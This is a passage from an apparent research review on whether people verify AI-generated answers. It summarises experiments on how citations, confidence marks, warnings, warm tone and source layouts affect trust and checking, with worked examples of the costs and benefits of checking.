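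|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

The warnings worked mainly by getting people to ask again. Among people who began by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, Spatharioti and colleagues found that, with highlighting, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the first answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the difficult choice. So people checked more when the tool showed them which number to doubt. But a second question helped because the researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult choice. Outside the laboratory, asking the same system again may produce the same mistake.

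### Who checks

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) made a chatbot's answers easy to check and recorded who checked them. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from the chatbot, which was based on GPT-4.1. Each participant automatically saw the chatbot's answers, with links to sources. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The right answer at the time was Suriname, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer named French Guiana, which is a French territory rather than a country.

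A "Web Search" button next to the chatbot opened Google results for the question, without an AI summary. People could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's memory.

Most participants either always looked beyond AI tools or never did. For every one of the six questions, 82 people visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool, while 63 never visited one and 54 did so for only some questions. The chatbot's accuracy on a question made no detectable difference to whether people visited other websites, but they were somewhat more likely to do so when they thought the question was hard for the chatbot.

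When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to check, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions, but only 54 people's browsing varied from question to question. Some of the 115 may have behaved the same way each time because they found all six questions doubtful, or none. Even so, the gap is another reason to be cautious about surveys in which people describe their own checking.

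People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites or AI tools, and more likely to send the experiment's chatbot a message. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as existing trust shaping behaviour. However, they measured trust after the task, so behaviour could also have affected trust, for example if people lowered their trust after catching the chatbot's mistakes.

Few people used the chatbot's own citations, which accounted for only about 1 per cent of the non-AI pages that participants visited. This resembles the Pew figure, but Pew measured the share of visits that led to a cited source, while Yazan and colleagues measured the share of opened pages that came from the chatbot. Their participants looked at plenty of pages through Google and other sites, so a company that counted only clicks on its citations would have wrongly concluded that almost nobody was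 checking.

People probably check less in everyday life than they did in this study. Many potential participants dropped out when they learned they had to install an extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording their browsing. They were also answering questions that the researchers had designed to be tricky, with a search button in front of them. The study counted a Google results page as a non-AI page, so some of these visits may have been only a glance at the extracts.

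The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone. About half the participants saw neutral answers, and the rest saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue. The warm style had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers, but it roughly doubled the estimated odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth subconsciously increases overreliance, leading people to accept more wrong answers. The evidence is fairly thin. The estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance there, so warmth may make people agree more in general. People were not significantly less accurate with the warm version on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth, and four of them disliked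 it.

### Whether checking helped

People in this experiment who visited more non-AI web pages were no more likely to be right, once the researchers accounted for whether the chatbot had given them the right answer. This held both when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. The chatbot's answer mattered most, and getting the right one multiplied people's odds of being right by nearly eight.

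Some of the questions were difficult because websites disagreed. The chatbot's wrong answer to each question was also a common mistake in search results, so a participant could easily find a page that repeated it. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people tended to stop once they found one page that agreed with the chatbot.

The web searches may still have been useful. The researchers did not randomly assign people to visit more pages, and people who were struggling may have opened more of them. Someone who found the right answer on the first page would count as having checked less than someone who opened ten pages and was still confused.

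People who visited other AI tools more often, including other chatbots and AI search summaries, were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used more of these tools than usual. They may have done better because they were more skilled or persistent, rather than because they used the other tools. The link with accuracy was clear only when the first chatbot was right, so any help from a second AI system seems to have been more in accepting correct answers than in catching mistakes. Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting another AI source, but their data don't show that doing so would make a given person more accurate.

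People who were familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check its answers significantly more often. People were less accurate in those cases when they felt familiar with the question's topic, perhaps because a wrong answer that sounds familiar is easy to accept.

People can also be too sceptical. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, including when it was right. Some said they preferred web results whenever the two disagreed. Counting only the wrong answers that people accept would miss the mistake of a driver who ignores a correct warning about the bridge because it came from a chatbot.

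Checking can make false beliefs stronger. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), summarised by Yazan and colleagues, people judged whether news stories were true. Searching online made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

### Did people check search results before?

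People may not have checked search results much before AI answers appeared. Google has shown extracts and direct answers above its links for over a decade, and earlier research cited by Chapekis and colleagues found that these features could also reduce clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54 per cent of the affected searches led to no outside click even with the overview hidden. Some of those searchers may have given up or rephrased the question, but others probably read an extract and believed it.

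Yazan and colleagues summarise two more experiments that compared people with and without AI help. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions and let them consult other sources. Those with an AI system used other sources less often and got fewer answers right than those without one. The same measurement problem makes it hard to tell whether AI reduced verification, because people without the AI system needed other sources to find an answer in the first place. The lower accuracy is more worrying, since it shows that the AI group did worse by looking less. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) had people choose the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites but did no worse.

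These results are consistent if the harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI system gives the right answer about road closures 98 per cent of the time and nobody checks it, while searchers read one page each and end up with the right answer 95 per cent of the time. The AI users check fewer sources but are right more often. If the system is right only 60 per cent of the time about small local bridges, its users do much worse, and because they don't click through to sources, they lose one of the few ways they could have discovered the errors.

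The evidence supports the common suspicion that people open sources less often when they get an AI answer, at least on Google. Hiding AI Overviews made people open more websites, and the Pew data suggest that people rarely open the sources an overview cites. The Washington Post experiment shows that how much website visits drop depends on where people are searching and what they want.

Nobody has shown that people check AI answers less than search results. Agarwal and Sen's extension tracked people's browsing, but their paper does not yet report how long people stayed on the pages they opened or how often they went straight back to Google. Biswas and Lin couldn't see what people did outside the chat. Spatharioti and colleagues showed that people accept an AI system's mistakes, but not that they would have caught similar mistakes in search results. To compare the two, researchers could show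 one group a false claim in an AI answer and another group the same claim in a search extract, then record how many people in each group look for a second source and how many believe the claim.

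## How citations, confidence marks and warnings affect trust and checking

A citation under an AI answer points the reader to the evidence. It also signals that evidence exists, which can reassure people who never check it. Someone who reads "The bridge is closed because of a crack" followed by a linked citation number may feel surer than someone who reads the sentence alone, even without clicking the link.

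This reaction makes some sense with human authors. A historian who cites page 212 of a parish register tells rivals where to look for a mistake, so a careless historian has a reason to leave the page number out. The reference is therefore weak evidence of care, even to a reader who will never visit the archive. An AI system has no such reason to leave out a bad link. If it attaches links to 95 per cent of its true statements and 95 per cent of its false ones, a link doesn't change the odds that a statement is true, just as a copied newspaper story doesn't. The reader learns something only by opening the link. Agnoli and colleagues' audit of Google's health summaries found something close to this pattern, as overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

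Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight young AI users in the United States. One, aged 17, said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", but had followed such links to websites that didn't exist.

Experiments on links, confidence marks and warnings measure different outcomes, and a mark can raise one while lowering another. Stated trust is the rating people give an answer, intention to check is what they say they would do about it, and observed checking is what software records them doing, such as pointing at a link or opening it. A driver might rate the bridge answer six out of seven, say they would check the agency's website before leaving, and then leave without checking it.

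### Links raise trust, even in wrong answers

The largest experiment on links is reported in Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). In spring 2024 they showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw plain text, some saw the text with clickable links, and others saw it with highlighting or other marks. After each answer, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias score and averaged the five ratings.

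Links raised this trust score by 0.09 points, equivalent to one reader in eleven moving up a full point. They also made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend, by 0.12 points on the same scale.

Li and Aral tested whether the quality of the links mattered by preparing a second version of seven of the answers, with one link in each replaced by a bad one. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the link group saw the bad version of three answers. Their trust in those answers was 0.02 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid or invented. Their test supports a narrower claim, because they changed only one link per answer, and a reader who opened a different link would have found nothing wrong.

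Better evidence comes from an unaltered answer. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI recommended some measures that governments use against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links still raised trust in this answer. The question was one of only three out of nine for which the increase was statistically significant on its own.

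People in the link group spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made 0.33 more clicks, but the clicks are weak evidence of checking. The software counted every click on the page, including those for entering ratings, and groups without links differed from each other by as much as 0.57 clicks. People spent the most time on the first answer they saw. Even so, those whose first answer contained a bad link trusted it about as much as those whose first answer didn't.

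Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded checking more directly in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. They had 303 people type in ten questions of their own, and GPT-4 answered each question in at most three sentences. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. The citations appeared as numbers, and people had to point at a number to see the web address. Some participants got relevant addresses, which the researchers had found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others got random addresses taken from other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about party etiquette.

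People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The differences may be less certain than they look, because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten of them.

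The lower trust in random citations is puzzling, because people could tell the two kinds apart only by hovering over them, which they did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 per cent). However, 42 per cent of the people who saw citations hovered over at least one, and each participant got the same kind throughout. Someone who found one absurd address may have trusted every later answer less.

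This could also explain why Li and Aral found no effect of bad links. Their participants saw one bad link in some answers, whereas Ding and colleagues' participants saw either only relevant links or only random ones.

Once people had looked at a random citation, it no longer seems to have raised their trust. Average trust was 7.55 when they had pointed at one, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. More generally, trust was lower in answers whose citations people had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this using Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so the people who check are those who already have doubts. But participants rated their trust after checking, and many had just seen a random address, so the checking itself may have caused the doubt. Pointing at a citation number is also a very limited check,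 since it shows a page's address but none of its content.

### Links can help people reject wrong answers

More trust in an answer is good only if the answer is right, and neither of these experiments tested whether links help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers included a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants then submitted their own answer to each question.

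| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The last column shows how much more often people followed Theta when it was right than when it was wrong. It starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to match what people already thought.

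Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Of the features the researchers added, only links made people agree more with right answers (by about 6 points) and less with wrong ones (by 10).

The benefit probably came from the people who opened the links. On average, people opened at least one link for about 26 per cent of the answers that had them, and did so no more often when Theta was wrong, so they had no special sense of which answers needed checking. Overall agreement with wrong answers fell by 10 points when 27.9 per cent of people clicked. If links made no difference to people who didn't click, agreement among those who did must have fallen by about 36 points (10 ÷ 0.279). If links reassured the people who didn't click, agreement must have fallen even further among those who did. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's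 answer when the linked pages contradicted it.

What people said about the answers was a less useful guide. Even when Theta was wrong, they were more confident in the answer they submitted if they had links (5.43 out of 7) than if they had neither links nor an explanation (4.92). Some had good reason to be, because they had just found the right answer on a linked page. People with links were also less inclined to ask Theta a follow-up question, and when Theta was wrong, links reduced the share who wanted to ask one from 65 to 47 per cent.

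These links were unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity and found that all of them were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate. The researchers got the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to defend a false claim, so a reader who clicked would usually find a page that contradicted Theta. The newspaper article headlined "Crack shuts bridge" would not contradict the AI answer, because it contains the same mistake. The audits of AI Overviews found that many real citations lead to pages that don't mention the claim, and such a page helps a reader less than one that contradicts the claim.

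Which design works best also depends on how often the AI system is right. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, Kim and colleagues' figures imply the following shares of correct final answers:

```
Nothing:                0.9 × 67.2 + 0.1 × 21.8 ≈ 63%
Links:                  0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8 ≈ 69%
Explanation:            0.9 × 78.2 + 0.1 × 17.2 ≈ 72%
Explanation and links:  0.9 × 79.9 + 0.1 × 23.1 ≈ 74%
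```

An explanation with links, which most retrieval-based systems provide, does best here. Links alone would do better only if the system were right less than about 57 per cent of the time. But on questions chosen to be hard, people given an explanation with links still accept 77 per cent of the system's wrong answers.

People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing, although the contradictions weren't designed as warnings. In one wrong answer, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. In another, it wrote that skin contains more water than lungs, but gave 64 per cent for skin and 83 per cent for lungs. Contradictions are a useful clue because they appeared in three of the 12 wrong explanations and in none of the 12 right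 ones. However, the researchers didn't assign them at random, and three questions are too few to rule out that something else about those questions explains the result. A system that wrote better false explanations would also contradict itself less often.

### Confidence marks

A system can help readers decide what to check by marking the statements most likely to be wrong. Li and Aral tested this with coloured highlighting. Green meant that a Google search had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found different content or nothing relevant. The colours described evidence on the web, although Li and Aral treat them as a measure of the AI system's confidence. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange marks than when it had both colours.

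Li and Aral conclude that showing the system's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. But no group saw green marks alone, so the experiment can't show the effect of high confidence by itself. The effect of the two colours together is also uncertain, because the 0.16 drop in trust is an average over both versions. If half of the answers had only orange marks, they would account for the whole drop (0.5 × 0.34 = 0.17). If a third did, they would account for 0.11, leaving only about 0.05 of the drop for the two-colour version.

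A drop in trust may also have been the right response. The researchers had highlighted claims in orange when they found conflicting evidence online, and a reader who learns of such evidence should become less sure. Less encouragingly, people who saw highlighting spent five seconds less on each answer than people who saw plain text. The researchers had removed the links from the highlighted answers, so these readers learned that a statement was doubtful but had nothing on the page to check it with.

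Warren and colleagues tested several kinds of marks on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with no mark, a high or low confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons plus a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". Participants couldn't click on anything in the screenshot, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing the marks.

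The type of mark accounted for only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in trust, and many marks produced no more or less trust than no mark at all. Plain confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, although most people interviewed beforehand had said they preferred percentages.

The level of confidence a mark expressed made more difference than its design. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and of those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Ratings for right and wrong answers differed by almost the same amount, at 3.77 and 3.62. The researchers had assigned the marks without regard to whether the answers were right, yet the marks affected ratings about as much as correctness did. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high.

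Confidence marks would be more useful if they were accurate. The label had about the same effect on right and wrong answers. If every right answer had a high-confidence label and every wrong answer a low one, the gap between their ratings would therefore roughly double, from about 0.15 to 0.30 points, which is still small on a five-point scale. Readers who had seen the labels prove correct many times might rely on them more, but participants in this experiment saw only one label.

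Participants then learned whether the answer had been right. After that, the type of mark no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness accounted for nearly half of the variation. This is reassuring if people eventually learn the truth, as someone who drives to the bridge does, but a person who takes the wrong dose may never find out that the chatbot's answer caused the harm.

Trust fell more after people learned the truth if the mark had expressed high confidence (0.57 points on average, compared with 0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly. But part of the difference may be because high-confidence answers generally started with better ratings, so they had further to fall.

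People also disagree about what a confidence mark means. Some interviewees took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". This person would treat a mark of 85 per cent as a reason not to check, but if the mark is the chance that an answer is correct, about one such answer in seven would be wrong.

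Earlier studies of highlighting that Warren and colleagues summarise also conflict. Do and co-authors (2025) found that people could validate an answer more easily, and trusted it more, when its phrases were highlighted according to how factual they were, whereas Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust. Bo and co-authors (2025) found that marking the uncertain parts led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones. The effect on trust presumably depends on how much of the answer is in a warning colour. Highlighting did help in Spatharioti and colleagues' car-buying experiment, where the wrong number was marked in red.

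Some marks affect trust even though they are unrelated to whether an answer is true. Li and Aral told another group that a certain percentage of users had found information on the topic helpful, but chose the number at random. Figures between 5 and 35 per cent lowered trust by 0.21 points compared with figures between 65 and 95 per cent. This effect was more than twice as large as that of adding links.

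### Warnings and the decision to check

Many chatbots display a disclaimer telling users to check important information. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) tested whether these disclaimers work. They ran a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an example to estimate how much each one affects people's choices. They asked 1,417 people in Germany about checking AI search answers on the 2024 European elections. The answers varied in their disclaimer, cited source, truth and topic, which gave 108 possible combinations.

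Knor and colleagues found that neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to check an answer. The content of the answer mattered more, and people were more likely to want to check if they already doubted its accuracy. Highly credible sources made people less likely to want to check, whether or not they trusted those sources themselves. That is risky when the cited page doesn't contain the claim. The researchers warn that cues meant to encourage checking may reduce it. Their results support this for credible sources, but for disclaimers they show only that there was no detectable increase in checking.

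A longer warning did no better on stated trust. Li and Aral gave one group Google's own account of how its AI search works, including its tendency to misrepresent facts, and trust barely changed (−0.01 points). The text also described the system's strengths, such as its use of "high-quality web results", which may have offset the warning.

Most AI users say they check anyway, as Kelley and colleagues also found. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Only 39 of them said they never verified its answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the AI's sources and seeing what other people had said on the subject. The least common were asking the AI how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. About 39 per cent said they double-checked when the subject was important or the stakes were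 high.

High stakes made people in the experiment warier: they trusted medical answers less than answers about gardening or physics. But this wariness applied to right and wrong answers alike, much as a general disclaimer does. "Check important information" appears under every answer, so it can't show a driver that the answer about this bridge is six weeks out of date. An orange mark on the word "closed" could show this if the system had found the agency's 2 April notice that the lane had reopened.

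Experiments have given mixed results on whether citations encourage checking. In Knor and colleagues' study, credible sources reduced people's intention to check, but Ding and colleagues found that people who saw five citations were more likely to look at one than people who saw only one. This may be because five citations give people more places to point the mouse. The two studies also measured different things, since people who don't intend to check an answer may still glance at an address that appears when they move the cursor.

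A reassuring link could also stop people from looking elsewhere, such as on the agency's website, but none of these experiments recorded that. Yazan and colleagues did track which other websites people visited, but every answer in their study came with links. An experiment that tracked browsing in the same way, but randomly removed the links from half of the answers, would show whether citations replace other kinds of checking or add to them.

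## Interfaces that make checking easier or require it

A driver who wonders whether to check the bridge answer is weighing the trouble of checking against the trouble of being wrong. Checking is worthwhile when

```
p × d × L > c
```

Here p is the driver's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and d is the chance that a check would expose the error. L is the loss the driver would avoid by catching the error, and c is the time and effort the check takes.

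If p is 10 per cent, d is 80 per cent and L is $50, a check is worth $4. That justifies a glance at a quotation beside the answer, which might take 50 cents' worth of the driver's time, but not a $6 search through the agency's long report. Now suppose the driver sees a row of citations and lowers p to 2 per cent without opening any of them. A check now seems worth only 80 cents, which still justifies the glance but not a $2 visit to the agency's website. If answers like this one are really wrong 10 per cent of the time, skipping that visit is a mistake.

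The formula leaves out the harm a check can do. A reader may open an outdated page and reject a correct answer. If that happens with 5 per cent of correct answers and each mistaken rejection costs $50, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × $50, or $2.25, which cuts the value of checking from $4 to $1.75.

A designer can change most of these quantities. A quotation beside the answer lowers c, a link to the right paragraph raises d, and a warning about one doubtful sentence raises p. The designer can also make readers look at the evidence before they see the answer.

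### What cheaper checking buys

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking in this way. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explaining the AI's answer did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In hard mazes, where following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, people given explanations accepted fewer wrong exits. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the explanations were simpler or when a right answer earned them more money.

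Explanations may often have failed to help elsewhere because checking them took as much effort as answering the question, so people had little reason to bother. But a maze contains all the evidence needed to check a route. To check an explanation of why the bridge is closed, the reader has to look outside the answer, because an explanation can be easy to follow and still be false.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible worker should keep checking an AI system's draft. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, so each minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error if there is one. Fixing it takes 10 minutes and missing it uses up 600 minutes later, so finding it saves 590. Checking for another minute is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error is above 1 ÷ (0.2 ×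 590), or about 0.85 per cent. The table applies Lijo's formulas to four cases.

| Case | True error rate | Rate the worker believes | Average minutes to find an error | Minutes spent checking | Drafts with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% | 5 | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| Better AI | 2% | 2% | 5 | 4.3 | 0.85% |
| Easier checking | 10% | 10% | 2.5 | 7.9 | 0.42% |
| Too much trust | 10% | 1% | 5 | 0.8 | 8.5% |

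A better AI system saves this worker time but lets just as many errors through, because the worker stops checking sooner. The work becomes more accurate only when the system's error rate falls below 0.85 per cent, at which point checking is no longer worth the worker's time at all. Making checking easier saves time and halves the number of missed errors. Trusting the system too much also saves time, but it lets through ten times as many errors as at the starting point.

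The exact figures depend on errors turning up at a steady rate. When Lijo tried other assumptions, the share of missed errors no longer stayed constant as the AI improved, but overtrust never made the work slower or more accurate. The model describes what a careful worker would do, but few people time their checks this precisely.

### Where the sources appear

Moving the sources to a different part of the screen is a simple way to make checking easier. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, randomly assigned 394 people to five versions of a chatbot, one of which showed no sources. The others presented the same details about each source (its title, website and a short extract) on a card, but in different places:

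- **Collapsed list:** a button above the answer opens the cards.
- **Hover card:** a card appears when the reader points at a citation.
- **Footer:** all the cards sit below the answer.
- **Aligned sidebar:** each card sits beside the sentence that cites it.

Participants asked the chatbot at least four questions and wrote a short essay on a disputed subject, such as universal health care. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), another 372 people did a similar task using the four layouts that showed sources, and had to cite at least four sources in their essays. The table gives averages per person.

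| Layout | Hovers over cards, 2025 | Hovers over cards, 2026 | Hovers over cards and citations, 2026 | Seconds spent reading opened sources, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed list | 3.8 | 5.5 | 23.7 | 69 |
| Hover card | 5.2 | 6.2 | 22.8 | 23 |
| Footer | 26.7 | 26.0 | 36.1 | 41 |
| Aligned sidebar | 24.0 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 52 |

In both experiments, people hovered over cards far more often when the cards were always visible. Some of this hovering was probably accidental, since a mouse will cross a row of cards on its way down the page. Readers with the other two layouts hovered over the citations in the text instead. If those hovers are counted too, the sidebar's lead over the hover cards falls from more than five to one to less than two to one.

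People rarely opened sources in the first experiment, with averages ranging from 0.32 clicks per person for hover cards to 0.85 for the collapsed list. The collapsed list also had the longest reading time in the second experiment, even though it produced little hovering. Perhaps people who could preview a source felt no need to open it, while those with the collapsed list had to click to learn what a citation referred to. A company that judged its layout by hovering alone could pick one that leads people to read less.

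The second experiment also measured how people used the sources. A language model scored each essay on skills such as combining several sources and relying on facts. When the chatbot had shown few citations, people with the sidebar scored lower than people with the collapsed list. He and Liu estimate that the sidebar group scored higher once the chatbot had shown more than roughly 18 citations over the whole conversation. The average participant saw about 26.

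This is modest evidence for the sidebar. The researchers assigned the layouts at random, but the number of citations depended on the conversation, so people who saw many citations may have differed in other ways from those who saw few. Participants had to cite four sources, which gave them more reason to use the cards than an ordinary reader has. An essay can also score well for its use of evidence while repeating a false claim from a cited page. Neither experiment included planted errors for people to find.

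In the first experiment, the sidebar also shifted people's views towards the position proposed in their essay question. He and Liu suggest that keeping sources constantly visible may make an answer more persuasive. That is a drawback if readers are persuaded without reading the sources.

### Showing the words themselves

A reader who opens a page still has to find the right sentence. Google's link previews help the reader judge who is speaking, but not whether the page supports the claim. A quotation beside the claim can help with that. If the answer says "The bridge is closed" and the quotation says "closing the eastbound lane until engineers have repaired the girder", a driver can spot the mistake without opening the page.

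Software can also check quotations more easily than paraphrases. But an answer made entirely of quotations would be awkward to read, and it couldn't combine facts from several pages into a conclusion that appears on none of them. A sensible compromise is to paraphrase in the answer and put the quotation next to it, along with the sentences on either side in case they limit the claim.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) offers a reason to do some of this work at the source. The paper points out that an author has to organise an argument only once, while every later reader has to reconstruct it. An AI answer may have only one reader, so organising it well saves little effort. The agency's report could have thousands of readers, as well as the AI systems that retrieve it. If the agency puts the lane, the date and the current status in one short paragraph,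 checking becomes easier for all of them.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when the evidence is in the same window as the AI's verdict. They name Consensus, a search tool for research, and the "Double-check response" feature of Google's Gemini as products that take this approach. In their experiment, 208 people saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click two boxes to read the documents behind the verdict. They then chose to use the verdict or to do more research.

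Participants opened the evidence far more often than people usually open links. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened at least one link for about a quarter of the answers. Part of the difference must come from the task, because Warren and colleagues' participants knew they were supposed to be checking facts. After early trials, the researchers had also removed the option of judging the claim true or false, because people were concentrating on the evidence and ignoring the AI.

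People could often tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. They used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts, but also 36 per cent of the wrong ones. They sent about a quarter of the correct verdicts for more research, though they might do this less often in everyday life, where they would have to do the research themselves. Since every group could open the documents, the experiment can't show how many errors the evidence prevented.

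In the study, 83 per cent of people who saw no written explanation opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had explanations. People seem to have treated the explanation as a substitute for some of the reading. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted wrong verdicts, perhaps because the explanations discussed particular passages and so made contradictions easier to notice.

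The researchers hid the names of the sources and told participants to treat every source as reasonably reliable. Participants complained, and some looked for other clues, such as whether a document contained statistics. Statistics are a poor substitute for knowing who compiled them, so a quotation needs its author and date beside it.

### Matching each claim to a passage

An answer can contain several claims, and a reader may check one and miss the others. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits both the answer and its sources into pieces and compares them. The tool works with a fixed set of research papers.

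1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model goes through each paper paragraph by paragraph and lists its claims. The tool then finds sentences in the paper that resemble each claim and stores them as possible evidence.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, a second model splits the answer into claims.
3. The tool selects the papers' claims that bear on the question, and the model pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing.
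4. The screen shows the papers' claims that the answer included in teal and those it left out in red. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered.

Unlike ordinary citations, the red cards address what an answer leaves out. If the bridge answer cited the agency's report, such a card could show that, according to the same report, only the eastbound lane is closed. A reader who checked only the words in the answer might confirm the crack and never learn about the lane.

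Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 people in research jobs at NASA. Each participant edited two texts of about 300 words that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They edited one with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that showed the source's exact words when they clicked on a sentence.

| Average | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
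| Trust in the language model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the model's draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

People trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its draft. The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, but those in confidence and similarity to the draft were not. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to process each new question.

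The amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance, though. Someone who checks a draft and finds it accurate will leave it unchanged, as will someone who never checks it, and a person can rewrite every sentence without correcting an error. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't count how many errors people fixed. They also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some because they rushed through the tasks without using the tools, which may be how busy readers would treat such an interface.

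The tool can also make mistakes. In a test on medical research abstracts, its first step found 88 per cent of the claims that people had marked, but only 62 per cent of the claims in a second dataset, where a language model had listed them. If the tool misses the agency's sentence about the eastbound lane, no red card appears, and the reader may conclude that the answer left nothing out.

### Making people look first

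Some designs force people to think before they can accept an answer, for example by making them wait or by asking for their own judgement before showing the AI's. Researchers call these features cognitive forcing functions. A 2021 study by Buçinca and co-authors found that such features made people less likely to accept an AI system's wrong answers. According to a summary of the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the features also made people less likely to accept right answers, and people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

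How much that matters depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a forced pause lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and of right answers by 5. If the AI is right 90 times out of 100, the pause prevents one mistake (10 per cent of 10) but causes 4.5 rejections of right answers (5 per cent of 90). The pause is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably true for the haulier with a forty-tonne lorry, but a commuter who wants to avoid a ten-minute detour would be better off without the pause.

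A wait by itself gives people nothing to check with. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to make the wait useful for checking. Their chatbot answers questions about food and health from a database of facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. The user first sees a short summary of the retrieved facts next to a diagram of how they connect. The answer appears after the user ticks a box to confirm that they have reviewed this material.

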